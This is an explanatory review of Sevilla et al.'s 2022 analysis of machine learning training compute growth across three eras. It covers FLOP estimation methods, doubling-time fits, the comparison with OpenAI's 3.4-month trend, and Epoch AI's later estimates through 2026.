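# Sevilla et al.'s Three Eras of Machine Learning Training Compute Growth

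## How Sevilla and colleagues measured training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos, estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training 123 notable machine learning systems since 1952 and fits growth rates to those estimates. It divides the record into an era of slow growth before about 2010, an era of much faster growth after it, and a third era, beginning in late 2015, in which a few companies trained far larger systems than anyone else. The usual reason for counting operations, which comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), is that progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and only computing power is easy to quantify. Regulators also want some indication of how capable a model may be before anyone uses it. In *Training Compute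 Thresholds* (2025), a report for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim and Sevilla, argue that training compute serves this purpose better than the alternatives because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They concede that its link to capability has weakened, partly because newer models also gain from extra computation when answering.

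### Operations, growth rates and doubling times

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP here is a count of operations, not the speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that chip makers quote. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its final training run. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, training compute was about 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, and up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

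Those two numbers differ by almost twenty orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), so researchers work with logarithms. In a log-linear fit they draw the best straight line through the logarithm of compute against publication date:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The constant *a* sets the level of the line. The slope *b* is the growth rate in OOMs per year, and two formulas turn it into more familiar quantities:

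doubling time in months, T = 12 × log₁₀(2) / b ≈ 3.61 / b

growth factor per year = 2^(12/T)

The table applies them to the four doubling times that matter most in this literature.

| Doubling time | Slope (OOMs per year) | Growth per year | Growth over ten years, if sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months | 0.17 | 1.5x | 50x |
| 9.9 months | 0.36 | 2.3x | 4,500x |
| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3x | 2.2 million x |
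| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5x | 42 billion x |

Growth in computing is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. People often extend it to computing performance in general. Doubling every two years means growing 1.4x a year, close to the rate in the first row of the table.

Summaries of the 2022 paper mix growth along a fitted line with the difference between two individual systems. Heim (2023), in a summary under the paper's title, put the growth in training compute at 55 million times over 12 years, which is what a doubling time of 5.6 months gives over that period. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web summary from the research group that now maintains the dataset, put it at ten billion times since 2010. The larger figure probably compares a small system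 from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

### Counting operations and timing hardware

Sevilla and colleagues took their estimation methods from the May 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Amodei and Hernandez had estimated the compute used to train 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from late 2017. They picked results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate it. They found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months and grown by a factor of more than 300,000 overall. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the record back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, although it aimed only to get the order of magnitude right for these older systems.

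AlexNet shows how both methods work, because its developers published enough for either.

The more direct method is to count operations. AlexNet's developers ran 1.2 million images through the network 90 times. Each image needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds to pass through the network once (the forward pass), and a multiply-add is two operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the network's weights to reduce its error. For each layer, that means calculating one gradient for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, and each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. A full cycle of training therefore costs three forward passes:

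1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The post prints the answer as 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably because 0.75 is a rounded figure.

The alternative is to start from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported training for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, mostly because processors spend time waiting for data, so the estimator has to assume a utilisation rate. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33%:

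2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

This agreement is closer than usual. Among the other systems for which OpenAI used both methods, the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.1 for Seq2Seq, a translation model, and by about 1.5 for an automated search for good network designs. Sevilla's group compared the methods on a few more models and found a largest gap of 1.7, which they report in Epoch AI's guide to the two methods, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. They prefer counting operations where possible, since utilisation is hard to guess.

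For language models there is a shortcut. Each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, or fragment of text, in the forward pass. That makes two operations, and the backward pass raises the total to six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes this calculation in an appendix. For GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the result is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounted for less than 10% of total compute in models of that period. The formula still gives a close estimate for newer models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare its result of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from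 a fuller calculation, a gap of about 6%.

Newer models and training methods require adjustments to the operation count. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs additional terms for the generated text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses eight operations per parameter per generated token instead of six, or ten if a second, reference model also processes the text. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) now describes the same two methods, hardware time and operation counts, as options and gives the factor-of-six formula. It lets developers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

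### The dataset and the fits

A system needed an explicit learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art to enter the 2022 dataset. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an especially important advance, or deployment in a notable context. Sevilla and colleagues looked for candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most-cited papers of leading conferences and the benchmark site Papers With Code. Papers from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so for these they relied on their own judgement.

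Sevilla and colleagues counted only the compute used in the final training run. Developers usually train many trial versions first, to choose the size of the network or the learning rate, but they seldom report how much compute these runs used. Often they do not report the compute for the final run either. *Please Report Your Compute* notes that none of the award-winning papers at three major AI conferences in 2021 gave an unambiguous figure. Leaving out the trial runs puts the whole trend line below the total compute used to develop these systems. It would distort the slope only if the share of compute used for experiments had changed over the years, and published papers rarely contain the figures needed to check that.

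Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty ranges. They drew 1,000 random resamples of the dataset and refitted the line to each one. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. Each uncertainty range covers the middle 95% of the resulting slopes.

Before fitting, Sevilla and colleagues dropped systems whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems published around the same time. The paper gives the window as 1.5 years on either side in the text but two years in a table, and the number of exclusions as five in the text but seven in a figure caption. The dropped systems often came from fairly new research areas, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. By default they kept high outliers, because they wanted to study frontier systems.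 Dropping only low outliers raises the fitted line. It may also steepen the recent part slightly, since the Hanabi and hide-and-seek papers date from 2019, near the end of the record.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Sevilla et al. list the weaknesses of their analysis in an appendix. Because the paper is about growth rates, these weaknesses matter mainly if they change the slope of the trend line, not just its height. For example, an error that made every estimate three times too low wouldn't change the doubling time.

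Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their individual estimates to be right within a factor of about two, based on the comparisons between methods. The comparisons were only possible for systems documented well enough to use both methods, and many systems had much less documentation. In the web summary, Epoch AI says that the team often assumed a utilisation of 10% and often had to guess the GPU from the year of publication. The guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, so the choice of utilisation alone can change an estimate three- or fourfold. The number format matters even more. In the guide's table of typical hardware for 2018, the average GPU manages 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, a twelvefold difference. A factor of two therefore seems fair for the well-documented systems but optimistic for the rest. This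 is consistent with the group's later practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its current database, gives each entry an error band of 3x, 10x or 31x, depending on how much guesswork went into it.

Even so, errors of this size have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate. If they are independent, they mostly cancel out and widen the interval a little. If they all run in the same direction, they shift the level of the trend. They change its slope only if they drift over time. Errors in utilisation could plausibly do this, because Epoch AI cites rates of about 25% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model of 2022. If true utilisation doubled over a decade while the estimators assumed a constant rate, the estimated slope would be too low by 0.03 OOMs per year, and a measured doubling time of 5.7 months should have been 5.4.

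Plain mistakes in the calculations are harder to assess. Sevilla and colleagues published their reasoning for every estimate and had received few corrections. They then write that they expect such mistakes to be "a significant source of error", but that sentence may be missing a "not". Scattered mistakes would add noise but have no obvious effect on the slope.

The small sample is a more serious problem, above all for the years before 2010, where the fit rests on 19 systems. A larger dataset would include more obscure papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. Adding them evenly across the decades would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1960s, so the added low-compute systems would be concentrated toward the end of the early period, flattening the line and lengthening its doubling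 time somewhat. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the coverage of the much larger database of June 2026, shows this imbalance, with 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. For the years since 2010, Sevilla and colleagues expect that adding more small systems would instead shorten the doubling time, because the largest systems appear to have grown more slowly than the others.

Sevilla and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their preference for notable systems, which tend to be large and recent. They think this preference makes their doubling times too long. But including more large systems at the recent end of the record also pulls that end of the line upward, which shortens the doubling time. The paper's regressions allow a rough test. For 2010 to 2022, the doubling time is 5.6 months whether or not the fit includes the roughly twenty systems classed as unusually large.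 For 2016 to 2022, including them lengthens it from 5.9 to 6.7 months. This is the direction Sevilla and colleagues predicted, but the intervals around the two figures overlap so heavily that the difference could be chance. Over the full period, the preference for large systems seems to have raised the line without changing its slope much.

The dataset also leans toward academic publications and papers in English. Sevilla and colleagues consider the language bias minor, since researchers publish nearly all notable work in English. Missing commercial systems could matter more. If companies had always kept the same share of their largest systems secret, the trend line would be too low but have the right slope. If they have become more secretive, the missing systems are the newest and largest, and measured growth is slower than actual growth.

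## The three eras, and why OpenAI found faster growth

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to each era. They also divided the systems from late 2015 onward into "large-scale" systems, which used far more compute than others of their time, and "regular-scale" systems, which were the rest. The third era therefore adds a new line above the existing one, and the existing line continues to 2022.

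| Period | Systems | Number | Compute along the line (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10²² | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 4 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²³ | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

One number here differs from the paper's main table, where the regular-scale trend ends at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That must be an error, because doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years multiplies compute about 40 million times, and the paper's other regressions end at 2 × 10²². The wide interval in the same row may come from the same error. Elsewhere, the paper gives an interval of only 5.1 to 6.2 months for regular-scale systems from 2010 to 2022. Its fit to 2010–2016 alone has an interval of 3.9 to 8.5 months and ends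 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues also round the first era's doubling time to 20 months in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion. Over 58 years, doubling every 18 months produces about 64 times as much growth as doubling every 21.3 months. The longer figure matches the fitted line, which rises by a factor of 6.7 billion, or 32.6 doublings.

### When growth sped up

The acceleration around 2010 is the firmest result in the paper. The interval for the early era's doubling time is 16 to 31 months or 16 to 25 months, depending on where that era ends. In the comparable fits for later years, no interval goes above 6.7 months.

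The date is much less certain, since compute did not jump at the transition. The choice of year matters mostly for the history of the field, because it changes the growth estimates only slightly. The second era's doubling time is 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010 (all 98 systems) and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012 (91 systems). Moving the end of the early era from 2009 to 2011 adds seven systems and shortens that era's doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months.

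OpenAI started its modern era in 2012, the year AlexNet won a competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many histories of deep learning start there too. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers had already done most of what made AlexNet notable:

- **Size.** Models at least as large had existed since the early 2000s. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, against AlexNet's eight.
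- **Graphics processors.** Researchers had proposed using GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and were training image networks on them by 2006. A 2009 network with 100 million parameters also ran on GPUs.
- **Results.** Cireşan's networks beat earlier methods at reading handwritten digits in 2010. In the same year a language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues beat its competitors on a test using *Wall Street Journal* text.

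Speech recognition also adopted deep learning early. Specialists held a workshop on it in 2009, and Sevilla and colleagues find evidence that most of the field had accepted it by early 2012, before AlexNet's win. Four leading speech groups set out that view in a joint 2012 paper.

These precedents make it hard to treat AlexNet as the beginning of deep learning. They support 2010 less strongly, since the evidence on GPUs alone would fit 2006 just as well. Choosing 2010 because several of these developments had come together by then is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't affect the growth rates.

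### Whether large-scale systems form a separate group

The large-scale line starts with AlphaGo, the Go program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2015. In the paper's regressions for 2016 to 2022, this line starts at about 1,300 times the training compute of the regular-scale line and ends at about 30 times. This narrowing may explain why Sevilla and colleagues describe the gap as 10- to 100-fold in the abstract, but say in the conclusion that it was 100- to 1,000-fold when the trend began. If both lines had kept their slopes, they would have met in about 2027, so the large-scale systems could not have kept growing more slowly than the others indefinitely and remained the largest.

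Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by looking at the graph. Afterwards they looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. For each system they calculated

Z = (log compute − average log compute of systems published around the same time) / standard deviation of those systems

and counted a system from late 2015 on as large-scale if Z was at least 0.76.

A rule like this will produce a "large-scale" group in almost any data. In a bell curve with no separate group, about 22% of systems lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In the sample for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 systems, or 24%, are large-scale. The size of the group is therefore not evidence that large-scale systems are a distinct kind.

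The cutoff is also debatable for individual systems. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 that could reasonably go on either side, among them OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, the image generator DALL-E and several large language models. They tested two lower thresholds on the data for 2016 to 2022:

| Threshold | Large-scale systems | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
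|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.5) |
| 0.6 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 months (4.6 to 8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 months (4.9 to 9.9) |

The results barely change across thresholds, which suggests that the exact cutoff matters little. This is little evidence about whether there should be a cutoff at all, because each lower threshold keeps all the systems above the higher one and adds only a few more.

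The trend among the other systems is better evidence that the large-scale systems form a separate group. From 2010 to 2016, compute doubled every 5.3 months, and the fitted line ended at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without the large-scale systems, the line for 2016 to 2022 starts at that same level and doubles every 5.9 months. With them included, it starts about three times higher. Sevilla and colleagues take this continuity as a sign that the large-scale systems broke away from a trend that otherwise continued.

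But this continuity is partly a result of the method. Sevilla and colleagues removed high-compute systems only from late 2015 on, and removing the top quarter of any group lowers its average.

It is also uncertain how much slower the large-scale systems grew. In the main results, the intervals for the two doubling times overlap between 7.7 and 9.0 months, and Sevilla and colleagues allow that the difference may be noise. With the narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months for regular-scale systems, there would be no overlap. The difference in slope is therefore fairly well supported if one accepts the grouping, but the grouping is less well supported. They write that they are "not confident in the distinction", and in their web summary they call the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper.

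### Record-setters, fields and the slower growth at the top

One way to avoid the threshold is to look only at systems that used more compute than any before them. For these record-setters, the doubling time was 19.9 months up to 2009, 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, and 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. The last two figures are based on seven systems each, and their intervals (3.1 to 11.9 and 2.3 to 19.3 months) are too wide to show whether growth slowed. Sevilla and colleagues give the last doubling time as one year in the text, but the fitted line rises about 250-fold in six years, which is much closer to the 8.5 months in their table.

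AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, later versions of AlphaGo from 2017, have a large influence on this result. Without them, the doubling time falls to 7.5 months, and the line accounts for 93% of the variation in log compute instead of 66%. Removing them also increases the sample from seven systems to nine, presumably because later systems that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count as records.

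Training compute grew rapidly in several fields of AI between 2009 and 2022. It doubled every 6.0 months in vision (25 systems, interval 5.1 to 7.4) and every 4.8 months in language (36 systems, interval 4.1 to 6.2). Across 19 systems from other fields, such as speech and robotics, it doubled every 6.8 months.

Games are the exception. The central estimate of the doubling time for 13 systems is 4.5 months, but the interval includes no growth. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data are too sparse, that different games are effectively different fields, or that nobody advanced games as steadily as vision or language. Game-playing systems are prominent in the early years of the large-scale trend line and language models in its later years, so its slope partly reflects the change in domain.

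Sevilla and colleagues offer four possible reasons for slower growth at the top:

- **A chip shortage.** From 2020 to 2022 GPUs were scarce, and in Germany and Austria some sold for up to three times the list price in 2021.
- **Engineering.** Very large models do not fit on one chip, so developers have to split them across many and keep the parts working together. Few teams knew how to do this.
- **Budgets.** One estimate put the cloud computing cost of Google's T5 language model project at $10 million, and T5 was far from the largest system of its time.
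- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained larger systems without publishing them.

The chip shortage came too late to explain a slowdown that began around 2018. Budgets fit the timing better. The paper cites rough cost estimates of $35 million in 2017 for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million in 2019 for AlphaStar (which played the video game StarCraft II), and $4.6 million in 2020 for GPT-3. The estimates come from different people using different methods, but they don't suggest that spending on the most prominent systems was rising.

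### Why OpenAI's growth rate was higher

Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to their own data for the period OpenAI used to estimate a 3.4-month doubling time, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017, and for the years after it. The table gives each doubling time in months, with its 95% interval and the number of systems.

| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
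|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2), n = 31 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1), n = 62 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8), n = 93 |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8), n = 24 | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0), n = 47 | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8), n = 72 |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5), n = 7 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6), n = 15 | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2), n = 19 |

For the years OpenAI studied, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The interval around the 3.7-month estimate also includes 5.7 months, so five years of data could not have ruled out that slower rate.

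Sevilla and colleagues think these numbers could reflect either a single trend that slowed after 2017 or two trends that OpenAI combined. In the second case, the large-scale systems made OpenAI's trend line steeper because they arrived near the end of its window. The researchers write that either using a longer period or separating out the large-scale systems is enough to explain the difference. Their figures support the longer period better as an explanation. Removing the large-scale systems lengthens the doubling time within OpenAI's window from 3.7 to 4.5 months, which closes about half the gap in slope, but it changes nothing over the whole period.

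Sevilla et al. favour two trends, partly because the single trend failed to predict later growth. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to OpenAI's graph and found that the compute of the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, someone would have needed to train a system with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

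This is good evidence against a single trend that continued at the same pace, but it is no evidence against a single trend that slowed, which is the alternative Sevilla and colleagues are considering. Separating the groups does not remove the slowdown either. The doubling time of the large-scale systems alone rose from 3.0 months before the end of 2017 to 8.7 months after it, and the intervals around the two estimates do not overlap.

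The other reason, they think, is that companies suddenly became willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects. They admit that outsiders cannot tell whether these were a new kind of project or a continuation of earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the growth of 2016 and 2017 to new training methods, custom chips and faster connections between them, which made it possible to use many more processors at once. The two explanations are compatible, since companies had more reason to pay for large runs once they could use that many processors.

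The table does contain some support for two trends. For all systems, compute doubled every 3.7 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, yet the doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than in either part. This can happen because the line for the earlier years ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the line for the later years starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. A single trend that slowed would have no such drop. Without the large-scale systems, the drop is only fivefold, as one would expect if those systems had pulled up the end of the earlier line. But a fivefold drop is still large, and it suggests that fits to such short periods depend heavily on which systems are in the sample.

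Later work tends to find a slowdown. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, used newer data from Epoch AI and kept only systems with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. A line that bends toward slower growth fitted these systems far better than a straight one. This selection is sensitive to outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, which set a very high record just before growth appeared to slow. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which replaced the 0.76 threshold with a simpler definition, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. This partly explains why OpenAI found very fast growth and Lyzhov found almost none. Epoch AI still found a slowdown without the two systems, but a milder one.

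Forecasts of compute depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, one of 5.7 months by about 1,500, and one of 9.9 months by about 67. In their web summary, Sevilla and colleagues describe earlier analyses based on OpenAI's figure as too fast by roughly a factor of two. That factor applies to the doubling time, and after five years the forecasts of compute differ by a factor of about 140. The slow growth of the large-scale group has not been a good guide either, since in November 2026 Epoch AI put the doubling time for frontier language models since 2020 at 5.2 months.

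## Estimates of the growth rate since 2022

In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted the trend again, using 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. The larger dataset gave a growth rate of 4.1x a year for 2010 to May 2024, close to the 4.4x that Sevilla and colleagues had found for 2010 to 2022. Models released after the first paper are a better test of whether the trend held, because they were not in the original fit. Fitting only those models gave 4.4x a year, but the interval was too wide to rule out either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

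| Models | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | From 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Notable | From February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5 to 11.8 | 5.6 months |
| Frontier | From 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
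| Ten largest language models | From about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

These are 90% intervals, so they are a little narrower than the 95% intervals of the 2022 paper would be for the same data. (For the last row, Epoch AI writes 90% in the text and 80% in its summary.)

Epoch AI recommended summarising the results as growth of 4x to 5x a year. Over five years, growth at 5x a year multiplies compute by about three times as much as growth at 4x. Most of the rows include the same large language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Fits to single companies gave 5.3x a year for OpenAI, 4.9x for Google DeepMind and 7.1x for Meta, but the interval for OpenAI runs from 2.5x to 10.2x.

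### What became of the third era

Sevilla and colleagues found that their large-scale models grew only 2.3x a year from 2016 to 2022, much more slowly than the rest. Epoch AI has since dropped the threshold that defined this group, 0.76 standard deviations above the mean of a model's contemporaries. It now defines frontier models as those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Under the old rule, adding small models to the database changes the average and the spread, and so changes which large models qualify. Adding small models doesn't affect a running top ten. One huge model also has little effect on whether others qualify, because a new model only has to beat the tenth-largest.

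On the 2024 data, growth from 2010 to May 2024 is 3.7x a year under the old definition and 5.3x under the new one. The gap between 3.7x and the original 2.3x is harder to interpret, because the newer fit also includes the fast growth of the early 2010s. The new definition's cutoff of ten hardly matters, since every cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives growth between 5.1x and 5.5x a year.

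Under the new definition, frontier models grew faster than notable models in general until about 2018 and at about the same rate afterwards. There is no longer a separate group of the largest models growing half as fast as the rest.

### One line, a bend or a jump

Epoch AI compared four trend shapes to find out whether the growth rate had changed. A simple exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A kinked exponential is two straight lines that meet, so the growth rate changes at some date without a jump in level. A broken exponential also allows a jump in level at that date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising.

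A more flexible shape always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of models and *L* measures how probable the data are under the fitted trend. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each extra parameter adds 5.8 points to the score. Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten points as very strong evidence for the trend with the lower score.

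For notable models since 2010, the single line scored best, ahead of the hyperbolic version by 3 points, the kinked version by 6 and the broken version by 9. But when Epoch AI refitted the trends to 1,000 random resamples, the kinked version beat the single line in 42% of them and the broken version did so in 46%, so an acceleration remains possible. In the kinked fit, growth since late 2018 is 5.6x a year, with an interval that extends above 100,000x. In some resamples the break falls so late that only a few models determine the second slope.

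Frontier models are a different matter. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the kinked version beats the single line by 21 points, and it wins in every resample. The best date for the slowdown is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The growth rate after the slowdown depends on whether the fit includes the two AlphaGo systems and whether it allows a jump:

| Fit to frontier models | Recent growth with the AlphaGo systems | Recent growth without them |
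|---|---|---|
| Kinked (no jump) | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Broken (jump allowed) | 4.4x (3.7 to 5.3) | 4.8x (3.8 to 6.0) |

In the main text, Epoch AI calls the 3.3x fit the best one when the AlphaGo systems are included. In its appendix, however, a fit that allows the trend to jump scores six points better and puts recent growth at 4.4x. Including the two systems therefore matters mostly when the trend isn't allowed to jump. Without a jump, the line has to rise toward two very high points from 2017, so it rises less steeply afterwards.

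Epoch AI excluded the two systems because they played games and used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. That distinction was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, where the model generates the text it learns from.

Epoch AI suggests that growth was faster before 2018 because most experiments were small relative to the available hardware, and researchers could scale them up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

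### Why language models grew faster

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year, nearly twice as fast as for frontier models. Epoch AI fit this trend to data starting in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that most language models now use. It had only 21 estimates for earlier language models.

Its explanation is that language models started with far less training compute than the largest systems of 2017 and caught up around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, the largest language models were themselves the frontier, so their compute could no longer grow faster than the frontier did.

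The ten largest language models fit this account. A single trend line through their training compute rises 10.0x a year, but a line with a bend in mid-2020 fits much better and rises 5.0x a year after the bend. For both figures to be roughly right, their compute must have grown about 25x a year in the three years before the bend.

The slower rate is less certain than the catch-up. If the trend is allowed to jump in 2020, growth afterwards is 6.7x per year, and Epoch AI considers rates of up to 7x consistent with the evidence. The full set of notable language models shows no clear slowdown, since a kinked trend outperformed a single line in only 23% of resamples. However, that set includes models of all sizes and is much noisier, so a slowdown would be hard to detect in it.

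### The current figure and the missing models

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval of 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard counts the top five models as frontier.

The dashboard also puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Growth of 5x a year would take 5.7 years to reach that total, so a line starting in January 2020 would end around September 2025. The total is a round number, but it suggests that the estimate contains little information about 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

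Developers now publish less of the information needed to estimate training compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. For several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times, which outsiders need to estimate compute by counting operations or from the hardware used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, lists training compute among the subjects on which they are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI, which scored 14.

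When the usual methods fail, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark results. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the new model's scores would normally require. This overestimates the compute of models trained more efficiently than usual. Training methods keep improving, so such errors would tend to make the estimated growth rate too high. Epoch AI tries to limit them by comparing models of similar efficiency, but it has to guess the efficiency of closed models.

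Most training compute figures for notable models are now indirect estimates. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) warn that these can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That error range applies to Epoch AI's least certain category and is not typical, but the category includes a model as important as GPT-4. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that half of the notable models have no estimate at all. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate.

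As with the 2022 dataset, such errors affect the estimated growth rate mainly if they drift over time. If estimates were right on average in 2020 and drifted steadily until they were three times too high in 2026, true growth would be 4.2x a year instead of 5x. If they drifted until they were 31 times too high, it would be 2.8x. The second case is extreme, since nearly all the recent estimates would have to be too high by the full width of the widest band.

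According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used considerably less. That limit, which includes reinforcement learning and other later training, is about a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of.

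Epoch AI notes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. This is consistent with growth of 5x a year, because that trend follows the largest models, and a few models could have been much larger than the rest. But the largest models are often not the best, so anyone who assumed that a leading model must lie on the trend line would have overestimated the training compute of many leading models.

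### Final runs and total research compute

Like the 2022 paper, all these estimates leave out the compute that developers use for experiments. There is now some evidence on how large a share that is.

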